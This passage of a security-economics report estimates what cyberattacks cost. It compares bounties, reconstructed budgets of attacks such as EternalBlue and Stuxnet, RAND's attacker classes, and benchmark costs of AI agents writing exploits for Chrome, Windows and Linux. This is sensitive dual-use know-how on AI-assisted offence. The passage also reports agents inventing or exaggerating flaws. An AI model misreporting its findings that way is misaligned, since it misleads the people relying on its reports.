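| Gaming company | $1–10 | $27,500 |
| Maker of customer-management software | Not solved | $12,000 |
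| Bank | Under $1 | $4,800 |
| Router company | $1–10 | $20,000 |

The AI costs, including failed runs, total at most $36, and the bounties total $92,300. On three of the challenges, the models succeeded in only 30 to 60 percent of runs. Each of those runs cost around $2, so each success cost roughly $3 to $7.

The human total is a sum of bounties, not a measurement of human work. Wiz does not give a source for the bounty amounts, which are presumably what the original finders received. The total includes $12,000 for the challenge that no model solved and nothing for two that the models solved. Counting only the seven solved challenges with a bounty gives $80,300, compared with at most $34 for the models, which barely changes the ratio.

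A bigger problem is that the people and the models did different work. The original finders had to discover that a flaw existed, while each agent received the address of a website that certainly contained one. A unique string of text, the flag, also confirmed when an agent had succeeded. Wiz found that without such a signal, agents reported flaws that did not exist and exaggerated minor ones.

An experienced tester solved all ten challenges before the models tried them, so Wiz could easily have collected a fairer human figure, but it doesn't report how long the tester took. If the tester needed two hours per challenge at $150 an hour, the nine that the models solved would have cost $2,700. The models would still be at least 75 times cheaper, but not 2,500 times.

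Wiz and Irregular also ran a less directed test, giving agents the domain that hosted all the challenges and asking them to find whatever they could. The agents often found several flags but not all nine, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They jumped between sites and seldom followed a promising lead far, whereas the human tester narrowed the search as evidence came in.

Even that domain was an unusually rich target, with ten planted flaws. On the open internet, an agent would spend most of its budget on sites where it finds nothing. If it spends $2 on each site and one site in 100 has a flaw it can exploit, each success costs $200. Wiz accepts that mass scanning needs a separate calculation, and says its figures also exclude the costs of developing the agent, adapting it to a target and employing a human operator.

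In one real investigation, a human cost less than an AI agent. Wiz asked the agent to work out how an intruder had got into a customer's machine, and it failed after about 500 actions over an hour. A human investigator, who had the advantage of watching the agent fail, then searched more widely and found the entry point in about five minutes. At $180 an hour, that time cost $15, which shows how little some human finds cost.

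The models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better on the broad search, but a more recent benchmark shows that better models wouldn't fix the comparison. SEC-bench's *OpenAI Codex (v0.115.0) + GPT-5.4 (xhigh)* lists past bounties beside the cost of an AI agent's work on the same flaws. The agent solved tasks with bounties totaling $486,000, out of $1.54 million. Several of these tasks had bounties of $55,000 and cost between $2 and $18 to solve. But researchers had already found and reported those flaws, so the agent was working on problems known to have an answer.

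### What the winner spent

Google awarded XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, $250,000 for an exploit chain against Chrome on Windows. XBOW's chief executive said in a press release carried by the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞 (*XBOW因發現影響十億使用者的漏洞而獲獎*, 2026) that the chain took one researcher six days and about $40,000 of computing. If the researcher's time cost $2,000 a day, the total was $52,000, about a fifth of the reward.

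The bounty overstates the cost of building the chain with AI almost fivefold, but it may understate the cost of doing the same work without AI. In *Zero to Calc in Six Days*, XBOW's account of the project, Dolan-Gavitt (2026) estimates that a chain like this used to take a four-person team six to nine months. At $15,000 per person per month, that is $360,000 to $540,000.

The $52,000 figure is incomplete. It excludes the cost of developing XBOW's platform, and the company's first submission took two months. XBOW also sells the service it describes as fast and cheap. The demonstration only had to open the Calculator program from a web page, so an attacker would have to pay extra for delivery and for the work inside a victim's machine.

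Exploits that take longer to develop can also earn less. Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* describes another AI-assisted Chrome exploit chain, which used five vulnerabilities and took three months of part-time work. Its developers received $117,000, less than half of XBOW's reward.

In theory, a bounty could be closer to what all the searchers spend in total than to what the winner spends. Suppose that 25 teams each spend $10,000 on the search and have equal chances of winning $250,000. Each team's expected winnings are $10,000, just enough to cover its spending. A twenty-sixth team would expect to lose money, so it stays out. Total spending then equals the $250,000 reward, although the winner has spent only $10,000.

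That result holds only if the teams know roughly how many rivals they have and care only about the money. Many searchers don't meet these conditions. XBOW said it would use the $250,000 to provide security for non-governmental organisations, so the publicity was probably worth more to it than the cash. Earlier it had reached the top of the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a bounty platform. According to *be skeptical of milestone announcements by young ai startups*, that leaderboard ranked members by reputation, which depends on how many reports they file and how many are accepted. XBOW had earned less than $40,000 there, which can hardly have covered the cost of building its system.

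### A prize that nobody claimed

An unclaimed bounty doesn't necessarily mean that an attack costs more than the reward. A contest run by Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days, shows why. In September 2016 the team offered $200,000 for the first exploit chain that could take over an up-to-date Nexus phone using only the owner's phone number and email address. The second entry would earn $100,000 and later ones at least $50,000, according to SecurityWeek. After six months the team had received no valid entries.

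Silvanovich (2017), writing for Project Zero, suspected three causes. Attacks on Android that needed no action by the victim were rare and hard to find, so six months may have been too short. The prize may also have been too low. Other contests offered smaller prizes but accepted attacks that required the victim to click a link, so some participants saved the flaws they found for those contests, even though someone else might report them first.

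Some people therefore knew of useful flaws that the prize didn't persuade them to submit. Others may have had better offers. TechCentral.ie's *Google's Android hacking contest fails to attract exploits* (2017) reports that critics said from the start that anyone with such an exploit could sell it for far more than $200,000. Suppose a team could have built the chain for $80,000 and sold it to a broker for $500,000. It would have stayed out of the contest, and so would a team that needed $400,000 to build one. The lack of entries is consistent with both cases, so it doesn't set a minimum on the cost.

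Other top rewards have gone unclaimed for long periods. Google's Android bounty programme paid over $550,000 in its first year, at an average of $2,200 per reward, but nobody earned its top reward for a complete remote chain (Android Developers Blog, 2016). Apple says no one has demonstrated broad unauthorised access to iCloud accounts, and it now offers $1 million for this. A successful claim would show that $1 million was enough for at least one capable person, but if nobody claims the reward, the cost will remain as uncertain as before.

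### Bounties since AI reports multiplied

Bounties have become harder to interpret since AI tools made reports easy to produce. In March 2026, Google warned of a surge in AI-generated reports, some of them describing flaws that did not exist (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). The next month, Google lowered payouts for Chrome and raised them for Android, where it now gives priority to the kinds of flaw that AI tools struggle to find, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*.

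Google also began to ask that each report include concrete proof, a feasible demonstration of the exploit and ideally a suggested fix, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. A researcher who suggests a fix does more work for the same reward, so equal bounties from different years may have paid for different amounts of work.

In June 2026, Apple instead capped submissions and introduced a 30-day cool-off period, as 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings* describes. Researchers can ask for a higher quota. Apple relies mainly on people to check reports, and its top reward was still $2 million in August, according to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026).

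On 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products. It had paid rewards of $100 to $31,337 for these reports. Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". It plans to announce a new format in early 2027, and its other programmes remain open.

In 2025, Google held four invitation-only hacking events that produced more than 380 reports and about $2.9 million in rewards, roughly a sixth of its payments for the year. Its annual total therefore partly reflects what invited researchers earned on selected targets. Google doesn't present these events as a response to AI reports.

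A lower bounty can therefore have several causes. Flaws may have become cheaper to find, or the maker's own AI tools may be finding them first. Alternatively, only the reports may have become cheaper to produce, leaving the maker with more worthless ones to check. This last explanation best fits the suspension of the open-source programme, since most of the submissions were invalid. The drop in the reward to zero doesn't mean that real flaws in Google's open-source software now cost nothing to find.

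The pattern of changes still gives some information about supply. Google cut rewards where reports were plentiful and raised them where AI tools do poorly, which suggests that it expects the harder flaws to stay scarce. Google can also change its rewards quickly. *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 13 October that Google was quadrupling its base rewards for Chrome's memory-safety flaws, which involve errors in how a program handles its memory. An analyst who estimated costs from those rewards would have concluded that such flaws had become four times as expensive to find since the spring, even though XBOW had built its six-day chain in August.

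## Reconstructed budgets of past attacks

Broker prices and bounties show what someone was willing to pay. Analysts can also estimate what attackers spent by rebuilding the budget of a known attack from its labour and purchases:

cost = people × years × annual pay × overhead multiplier + purchases

The overhead multiplier covers what an employer spends on top of pay, such as offices and equipment. For example, four people who each earn $120,000 a year and work for six months cost $240,000 in pay. A multiplier of 1.4 raises that to $336,000, and $20,000 for servers brings the total to $356,000. Outsiders seldom know every input. Team size is often the hardest to find out, and labour cost is directly proportional to it.

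### EternalBlue

Halstead and Righetti apply this method to EternalBlue, a Windows exploit that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed by 2012 and later lost to the Shadow Brokers. They take the overhead multiplier from RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a study of a private exploit collection.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 year | Press report that NSA analysts spent nearly a year on it |
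| Annual pay | $130,000 | NSA hacker's 2024 salary of $177,459, converted to 2012 dollars |
| Overhead multiplier | 1.4 | RAND's 2017 study |
| People | 1, 3 or 5 | Assumed |

One person would have cost $182,000, three people $546,000 and five people $910,000. Only the time spent comes from reporting on the project. The pay figure is right only if hackers' salaries have risen about as fast as consumer prices since 2012. The team size is a guess that accounts for the entire fivefold range, and a team of ten would have cost $1.82 million.

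The totals are in 2012 dollars. Halstead and Righetti calculate that they would be 1.4 times as high in 2026 dollars, or about $255,000, $764,000 and $1.27 million. The high case then exceeds their general range of $100,000 to $1 million for an elite exploit, though elsewhere in the same report they put the upper end at $10 million.

Better defences have probably raised the cost further. Matching EternalBlue now requires a chain of three or four exploits. If each took as much work as the original, the middle estimate would rise to between $2.3 million and $3.1 million, but each may well take less.

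The calculation also covers only a successful project. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that the NSA may have paid for other attempts to find Microsoft exploits of this quality. If two more teams of three had each spent a year and found nothing, the agency would have spent $1.64 million for one exploit.

However, the NSA used EternalBlue for at least five years. Spread over that period, the middle estimate comes to about $109,000 a year before upkeep, so any single operation that used the exploit cost far less than developing it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report on protecting AI models from theft, notes that states reuse their capabilities, so one more attack costs them much less than the full cost of a capability, such as $500,000 for a Chrome exploit, which analysts often use to judge an attack.

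### The WannaCry and NotPetya worms

North Korea and Russia paid nothing to develop EternalBlue, because the Shadow Brokers had published it before the attacks. They paid only to build the worms. According to Halstead and Righetti, all the software was free except the payload, which would cost about $1,000 today, so nearly all the cost was skilled labour.

Security researchers found an early version of WannaCry, which could not yet spread by itself, three months before the attack in May 2017. The United States has indicted three North Koreans for making the worm, but others may have been involved. Halstead and Righetti therefore try several assumptions:

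| Case | People | Months | Person-months | Cost at US pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 3 | 3 | $46,000 |
| Middle | 3 | 4 | 12 | $182,000 |
| High | 5 | 5 | 25 | $379,000 |

Halstead and Righetti give their estimates only in person-months. The last column converts these to dollars at the EternalBlue rate of $182,000 per person-year, including overhead. North Korea presumably pays its hackers much less, so the column shows what the work would have cost an American employer.

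In the middle case, the WannaCry worm cost a third as much as the EternalBlue exploit. But the ranges overlap, and if one person wrote the exploit while five built the worm, the worm cost twice as much. Halstead and Righetti therefore treat the timelines as only weak evidence that the exploit was the harder part. Their stronger argument is that, in the dataset they use, WannaCry and NotPetya are the only major worms after 2009, and both appeared within three months of EternalBlue's leak.

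The remaining work still seems to have been difficult. The leaked exploits were available to everyone, yet no individual hacker or criminal group launched a worm as damaging as WannaCry before most users had installed the patch. EternalRocks, a worm that appeared a month after the leak, used seven of the stolen NSA tools to WannaCry's two, but it carried no destructive payload and its developer soon shut it down.

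WannaCry was badly finished. It stopped encrypting new machines after seven hours because a researcher triggered its accidental kill switch. Its bitcoin addresses received only about $250,000, partly because of errors in its payment system, and it is unclear whether North Korea ever cashed any of this out. Halstead and Righetti estimate the damage to victims at about $1 billion, so a low development budget was enough to cause great damage, though not to earn a reliable income.

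NotPetya was better tested and probably cost more. Its Russian developers began work in December 2016, six to seven months before they released it. To deliver the worm, they also broke into the maker of M.E.Doc, an accounting program used by 80 percent of Ukrainian firms. At the same rate, five people working for seven months would have cost about $530,000, but the team's actual size isn't public.

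### RAND's estimate of $30,000 per exploit

The RAND study that supplied the overhead multiplier also includes rough calculations that, according to Halstead and Righetti, suggest an exploit cost around $30,000 to develop in 2017. Their middle estimate for EternalBlue is 18 times as high.

Most of the gap probably comes from labour time. One research team told RAND that each of its researchers delivered about four fully working exploits a year. At $30,000 each, those would cost $120,000, a plausible annual cost for one researcher. The middle case for EternalBlue assumes three people worked for a year on one exploit, which is 12 times as much labour. The remaining factor of 1.5 comes from a higher annual cost per person. RAND may have calculated the $30,000 differently, but the two figures are consistent.

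The exploits probably also differed in power. EternalBlue was an elite exploit, but Halstead and Righetti point out that it is unclear how strong the exploits behind the $30,000 figure were. Costs vary widely between kinds of exploit, so an average is a poor guide to the cost of the best ones, just as the average bounty is a poor guide to the top reward.

The cost per exploit also depends on who does the work. RAND charts the output of 21 researchers who contributed to the private collection. Three developed 92 of the 204 exploits, while six developed only one each. RAND left out some sensitive data, so output may have been less uneven than the chart shows. The most productive researchers may also have benefited from working when easy flaws were still plentiful. Even so, a group that employs one of the best researchers could pay a small fraction of what another group pays for similar work.

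RAND also asked researchers what share of the crashes or bugs they triggered became useful exploits, and their answers ranged from 0.5 percent to 50 percent. At 1 percent, a researcher has to examine 100 bugs for each useful exploit, compared with two at 50 percent. The researcher who gave the highest figure used a method that avoided many useless bugs and tried to exploit every vulnerability found.

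An exploit that works in a laboratory, where the researcher controls the machine and the network, may then need more work before an attacker can rely on it. A real target may be under heavy load or running different software components, and either can make the exploit fail. RAND found that success often depends on the operator's training and experience, which a development budget does not include.

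### Stuxnet

The estimate that Stuxnet cost $1 billion to $2 billion has a weak basis because it reached the public third-hand, without a supporting calculation. SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware* attributes it to an investigation by the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant. Michael Hayden, who headed the CIA at the time of the operation, reportedly gave the figure to one of the newspaper's sources.

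The prominent malware researchers Costin Raiu and Mikko Hypponen doubted the amount. In *Stuxnet*, the security writer Cluley found it hard to take seriously without an explanation of how anyone had calculated it.

Accounts also differ on what the money paid for. SecurityWeek and Dark Reading's *US, Israel Used Dutch Spy to Launch Stuxnet Malware Against Iran* describe it as the cost of developing the malware, while Halstead and Righetti treat it as the cost of the entire operation.

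Their reading is more plausible because the software alone could hardly have cost $1 billion. They collected estimates of $3 million to $20 million, in 2005 dollars, for the malware and its exploits, and labour estimates ranging from months to dozens of person-years. At the rate used for EternalBlue, $1 billion would pay for about 5,500 person-years.

If both sets of figures are right, software made up at most 2 percent of the total, and at least $980 million was spent on everything else. It is unknown how much of that paid for centrifuges and testing and how much paid for intelligence work. The intelligence work took years. De Volkskrant reported that the Dutch intelligence service recruited an engineer, Erik van Sabben, in 2005, about two years before the malware began its sabotage. He allegedly brought the malware into the Iranian plant on a water pump. Ralph Langner, who analysed Stuxnet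 in depth, disputes that a pump could have carried it, and earlier reports said it was brought in on a USB stick.

Langner, quoted in *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier 2013), estimated that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went on hiding the attack, because the damage had to look like ordinary equipment failures. If this expert judgement is right, an attacker who didn't mind being noticed could have developed similar malware for less than half the cost. Langner concluded that later attacks on industrial equipment might not need a state's resources. Stuxnet's total cost is therefore a poor guide to the cost of sabotage in general.

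### Working hours in state-linked attacks

Analysts can also count working hours instead of pay, which differs greatly between countries. A 2023 attempt looked at the SolarWinds operation, in which hackers linked to the Russian state hid malware in an update to widely used business software. Technology executives told a US Senate hearing that at least 1,000 engineers had taken part. The hackers had breached the executives' companies, so the executives had a reason to exaggerate.

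The estimate assumes 200 people each working 40 hours a week for eight weeks, or 64,000 hours in total. It sets a lower bound of 10,000 hours for state-linked attacks on valuable targets in general, partly because of the infrastructure such attackers build. The Chinese group APT1 used about 1,000 servers around the world, and assembling a network of that size might take 10,000 hours by itself, though that figure is a guess.

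At $91 an hour (the annual EternalBlue rate divided by 2,000 working hours), 10,000 hours cost $910,000 and 64,000 hours cost $5.8 million. Taken literally, the executives' statements would mean that 1,000 engineers worked full time for the 14 months between the first test code and the operation's discovery, for a total of 2.3 million hours and about $212 million.

The count was meant to help estimate how quickly AI systems could do the same work. If 100 agents with human-level skills each worked at five times human speed, they could finish 10,000 hours of work in 20 hours. In practice it would take longer, because many tasks can't begin until others have finished and some involve waiting for a victim to act. The count doesn't give the AI's cost, which depends on how many tokens the agents use.

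### RAND's attacker classes

Halstead and Righetti judge who could afford an attack using five classes of attacker from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND's definitions cover the attackers' skills and existing resources as well as people, time and money.

| Class of operation | People and time | Maximum budget | Existing resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur attempts | One person with some expertise, several days | $1,000 | None |
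| Professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure |
| Standard operations by leading state institutions | 100 people in various professions, a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state support |
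| Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built over decades |

RAND stipulated these budgets rather than measuring them. It developed the classes in consultation with experts and describes them as thresholds on a continuum. The classes were meant to help AI companies match their defences to different attackers, which requires a common scale but not accurate figures for any group's spending.

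Halstead and Righetti reason that a ten-person group can probably afford an elite exploit, because the estimated cost of $100,000 to $1 million fits within the group's $1 million budget. But the cost estimate depends on an assumed number of NSA staff, and RAND chose a round number for the budget. The comparison is therefore precise enough to rule out a hobbyist with $1,000, but not to settle cases close to the limit.

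RAND also cites figures for real spending, which allow a rough check on these budgets. North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations, enough for 40 to 80 operations at $10 million each. The US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, and a $1 billion operation spread over four years would take about 7 percent of that each year. Such states could therefore afford the upper budgets, although this doesn't show that a typical operation costs that much.

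The budgets don't always cover the labour specified in the class definitions. At the EternalBlue rate, ten people working for six months cost $910,000, just under the limit for their class, but a hundred people working for a year cost $18.2 million, almost twice the limit for theirs. Either those hundred people earn much less than American hackers or the budget leaves out some of their pay. The budget excludes infrastructure the attackers already have, so building such an operation from nothing would cost more.

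RAND puts insiders, such as a disgruntled employee, in the same class as crime syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment. An insider may spend almost nothing, so the class's $1 million budget doesn't describe what an insider attack costs.

Money is also a poor measure of skill. Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) how likely an attacker in each class was to be able to develop an elite exploit within a year. The table shows the median answers beside Halstead and Righetti's own estimates.

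| Attacker | Halstead and Righetti | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Individual professional | 0.1% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Team of ten | 6% | 1% | 25% |
| State team of 100 | 33% | 27% | 70% |
| State team of 1,000 | 95% | 94% | 95% |

Only four experts and 13 superforecasters answered these questions, all before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Still, a ten-person team's estimated chances are 25 percent or less in all three columns, although its budget would probably cover the work. The respondents evidently thought such teams lacked skill more than money. An AI model that supplied the skill could change these probabilities even if the cost of an exploit stayed the same.

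RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) covers how to protect the techniques behind AI progress, which can leak through documents or conversations. It keeps RAND's earlier definitions of all five classes, including the budgets. It also lists 44 methods of attack, six of them specific to this kind of secret, and adds a new set of security levels matched to the five classes.

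Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also report that experts considered several methods feasible even for amateurs, such as using exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. These methods succeed mainly because of the defender's mistakes. A company could therefore lose a valuable secret to someone with a $1,000 budget, however much an elite exploit costs.

The definitions haven't changed since 2024, so they don't account for the work AI agents can now do. One person with $10,000 and agents that can replace several experts would still be in the second class by headcount and budget, but might be able to carry out operations that RAND assigns to a team of ten.

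## What AI exploitation of known flaws costs in tests

RAND's classes are based on skilled people doing the work. To measure the cost when an AI agent does it, researchers give a model a flaw, or a small piece of software that contains one, and record how often it produces a working exploit and how much they actually spend on each test. They can test different models on the same flaw.

The results depend heavily on the test conditions. A model given a patch, or an input that crashes the program, doesn't have to search for the flaw. Switching off a defence can remove the need for a second exploit. Some researchers count a crash as a success, while others require full control of the machine. The cost per success also looks much lower if researchers leave out failed runs.

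### Browsers and operating systems

Most of the detailed figures for well-defended software concern two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic ran the first Firefox test in early 2026, and Carlini and colleagues ran the second Firefox test and the Linux test. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports the Windows test, and *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) reports the Chrome test. A sandbox stops code that has taken over one part of a program from reaching the rest of the machine.

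| Test | What the model received | Defences | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, Opus 4.6 | Flaws it had already found | Browser sandbox removed | Reading and writing a local file | 2 exploits for about $4,000 |
| Firefox, Mythos Preview | Known flaws, each with a crash | Browser sandbox removed | Running the attacker's code | 181 successful runs, cost not published |
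| Linux, Mythos Preview | Public records of patched flaws | On, but the attacker needs a permission that is off by default | Administrator rights | Over half of 40 attempts; two examples under $1,000 and $2,000 |
| Windows, Mythos Preview | Program before and after the patch, and Microsoft's notice | On | Full system rights | 8 of 21 flaws for $15,700 |
| Chrome's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview | Source code and patch | On | Running the attacker's code | 18 of 41 flaws for about $25,000 |

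The first Firefox test cost $4,000 for several hundred runs and produced two exploits, so each exploit cost about $2,000 with failures included. Anthropic called both exploits crude because Firefox's sandbox would have contained them. An attacker targeting a real browser would have needed another exploit to escape the sandbox.

Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports 250 runs in the second test, five on each of 50 flaws. Mythos Preview's 181 successes therefore amount to a 72 percent success rate, compared with under 1 percent for Opus 4.6. Those successes cover at most 50 different Firefox flaws.

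Mythos Preview lowers the cost per success by a smaller factor than it raises the success rate, because each run costs more. If Opus 4.6 also made 250 attempts, each cost $16. In Lee and Brumley's test, a Mythos Preview run cost about seven times as much as a run of Opus 4.7, a close relative of Opus 4.6. At seven times $16, Mythos Preview's 250 Firefox runs would have cost $28,000, or $155 per success. That is about a thirteenth of Opus 4.6's $2,000 per success, while Mythos Preview's success rate was 90 times as high.

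The 72 percent success rate doesn't carry over to other software. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitGym, a set of 898 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the Linux kernel and other open-source programs. With defences off and a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases, or 17 percent, and Opus 4.6 did so in 15 cases. The paper gives no costs, but if each attempt cost the same, each success would cost about four times as much at a 17 percent success rate as at 72 percent.

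For the Linux test, Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws, which it narrowed to 40 that looked exploitable. They published costs for only two of the successes, chosen because they best showed the model's abilities. One took half a day and cost under $1,000. The other combined two flaws, took under a day and cost under $2,000. More than half of the 40 attempts succeeded, so including the failures would less than double the cost per exploit if failed attempts cost no more on average than successful ones. Even if every attempt cost $2,000, the average cost per successful exploit would be less than $4,000.

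Carlini and colleagues say that turning a patch into an exploit used to take a skilled researcher days to weeks. At the pay rate Halstead and Righetti used for EternalBlue, $2,000 buys a little under three days of such a researcher's time. The model therefore costs much less than a researcher who needs three weeks. It is no cheaper than one who needs two days, but the attacker doesn't have to recruit it.

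Windows is harder to work on because Microsoft doesn't publish the source code. Mythos Preview could still crash the machine using 18 of the 21 flaws, for about $2,200 in total, or $122 each. Full control cost about $2,000 per exploit, roughly 16 times the cost of a crash. An estimate based on the cost of crashes would therefore be far too low for working exploits.

The $15,700 probably includes the runs that failed, though Xiao and colleagues don't say. They ran the model three times on each flaw, or 63 times in all, which averages $249 a run, close to the $204 that Mythos Preview's runs cost in the Chrome test. All eight exploits give full rights to someone who already has an ordinary account on the machine. Xiao and colleagues point out that a real campaign also involves finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection.

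The Chrome test gives the clearest cost per success because Lee and Brumley report the average cost of all runs, including failures. Mythos Preview made 123 runs, three per flaw, at an average of $204 each. That comes to about $25,000, or about $1,400 for each of the 18 flaws it exploited. The exploits take over the JavaScript engine, which in a browser is roughly equivalent to controlling one tab. Controlling the whole computer would take at least one more exploit. The test also leaves out what Lee and Brumley call weaponization, such as adding a useful payload and evading security software. It doesn't check whether an exploit works on other versions of the engine.

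Weaker models had cheaper runs but exploited almost no flaws. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, cost $51 a run in the same setup, or about $6,300 in total, and produced no complete exploit. When Lee and Brumley ran it through OpenAI's own coding tool, the average fell to about $10 a run and the model exploited one flaw, in a run that cost $17.80. Counting all 123 runs, that exploit cost about $1,230, slightly less than Mythos Preview's average. But an attacker who needed to exploit one of the other 40 flaws would have spent that money without success.

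Spending more on the same model didn't always help. Lee and Brumley also tried sending the model reminders during the run, such as telling it to continue when it stopped early. The reminders raised Mythos Preview's average cost to $299 a run, but the model exploited 16 flaws instead of 18.

### A bill that includes human time

None of these costs include wages, and one Chrome exploit shows how much wages can add. Mohan Pedhapati, the chief technology officer of the security firm Hacktron, used Opus 4.6 to build the exploit and attack the chat program Discord, which contained a copy of Chrome nine major versions out of date. Security Affairs' *AI Model Claude Opus turns bugs into exploits for just $2,283* reports that the project took a week, $2,283 in model use and about 20 hours of Pedhapati's time, and puts the total at about $6,283. That total implies a rate of about $200 an hour for his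 time, which makes up 64 percent of the cost.

The $2,283 includes the cost of failed attempts. In Hacktron's *I let Claude Opus to write me a Chrome exploit*, Pedhapati describes 22 sessions in which the model tried 27 approaches that didn't work. He did not tell the model how to exploit anything, but he stopped sessions that were making no progress and steered it towards more promising flaws. Someone without his experience might have taken longer to recognise failing approaches and so spent more on them.

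Pedhapati's project used 2.3 billion tokens at an average of about $1 per million, a fifth of Opus 4.6's list price for input tokens, which are cheaper than output tokens. The average was probably this low because an agent sends the model mostly the same text at every step, and providers charge much less for text they have recently processed. Lee and Brumley found that connecting directly to the provider, instead of through an intermediary that lost this discount, halved the cost of a run without changing the results. The same number of tokens could therefore cost very different amounts, depending on how much of this discount applies.

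### Heelan's experiment and the number of hackers

In January 2026 the security researcher Sean Heelan tested whether Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 could exploit a zero-day flaw with no public exploit in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. An agent based on Opus 4.5 had found the flaw earlier, so the results exclude the cost of finding it. Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* describes six scenarios with different defences and goals, such as opening a command line or writing a file. An automatic check confirmed each success.

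GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four. Together they produced more than 40 distinct exploits, most in under an hour. Heelan ran each agent ten times and limited each run to 30 million tokens, which cost about $30 with Opus 4.5. If he ran each agent ten times in each scenario, there were 120 runs and at least a third succeeded. At $30 a run, the average exploit would then have cost no more than about $90.

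The hardest scenario needed a larger budget. GPT-5.2 had to write a file with several modern defences turned on and the program's own file functions removed by Heelan. The successful run took just over three hours, used 50 million tokens and cost about $50. However, Heelan ran four agents in parallel and puts the true cost closer to $150.

Heelan concludes that token throughput, the number of tokens a group can use in a given time, will soon limit its hacking more than the number of hackers it employs. This applies to tasks, such as exploit development, where an agent can search for a solution without human help and has a fast and accurate way to check whether it has succeeded. In the experiment, harder scenarios took more tokens, and the models were still finding solutions when Heelan's budget ran out.

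The Chrome test supports this only in part. Lee and Brumley found that runs of the weaker models got stuck with widely varying amounts of their token allowance left, which suggests that most were limited by ability rather than tokens. More tokens did help one later model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5 percent on a newer set of Chrome flaws under the usual limit of 300 steps and 11.5 percent under looser limits. Token throughput seems to matter once a model is good enough for the target, but extra spending achieves little before then.

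Heelan also acknowledges that QuickJS is at least ten times simpler than the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, and that the prediction is less certain for work inside a victim's network. An agent can fail repeatedly while developing an exploit on its own machine, but one wrong action in a live network can alert the defenders and end the operation. Heelan suggests watching whether companies manage to automate the work of the engineers who keep large computer systems running, because mistakes in that work can also be irreversible.

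At $1 per million tokens, a criminal group with $1 million could buy a trillion tokens, enough for about 33,000 runs of the size Heelan used. It would run out of worthwhile targets, or of people to exploit the access, long before it ran out of tokens. Tokens would limit such a group's exploit development only against much harder software.

### Two security firms' figures

The lowest widely reported cost comes from Quantro Security's *The $3 Exploit* (2026), a press release for a study of known flaws. Quantro's AI agents produced verified exploits at a median cost of $2.83 and a median time of 11 minutes. The company has a commercial interest in the subject and released two free tools with the study, including one that rates how easily AI could exploit a flaw.

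*The $3 Exploit* (Callahan, 2026) describes how Quantro's system tried to exploit 3,029 published flaws between April and June 2026, mostly in open-source software that is easy to run in an isolated copy. The system started the vulnerable program, ran the exploit and looked for an effect it had specified beforehand. The exploit then had to fail against the patched program, and a harmless input had to produce no effect. These are good checks against false successes.

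The system succeeded on 2,183 flaws, or 72 percent. The $2.83 figure is the median cost of those successes. It excludes the 846 failures, which may have cost more because an agent can keep trying until it reaches its limit. A few expensive exploits could also raise the average cost of a success well above the median. If the average success cost $5 and the average failure $20, the cost per successful exploit, including failures, would be about $12.75.

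The $2.83 also covers only computing, not human work. Loginsoft, a security company, verified 998 of the results. If each check took a specialist 15 minutes at $100 an hour, it would cost $25, almost nine times the median computing cost. Callahan calls Loginsoft's check independent, but Quantro's press release names Loginsoft as a research partner.

Many of the exploits may also be worth little to an attacker. According to Callahan, 89 percent of the flaws the agents exploited are missing from the US government's list of flaws known to have been used in attacks. Callahan takes this as a warning that defenders are ignoring flaws that AI can now exploit. That may be right, but attackers may also have passed over many of these flaws because few valuable targets run the software, which remains true even if an exploit costs only $3.

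*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang et al., 2024) gave a well-known earlier estimate of $8.80 per exploit for GPT-4. That estimate is now of historical interest only, because it covers 15 flaws and a model that is long out of date. The difference between $8.80 and Quantro's $2.83 doesn't measure a fall in price, because Quantro tested different flaws and far more of them.

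Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* comes closer to measuring such a fall because it tested successive models on the same flaw, a critical zero-day in Chrome's JavaScript engine that was not in the models' training data. At first, the best model ran for 25 hours at a cost of $350 without finding it. In July a model found it for $43, and in September one found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. The models only had to find the flaw, not exploit it, so these figures aren't comparable with Quantro's.

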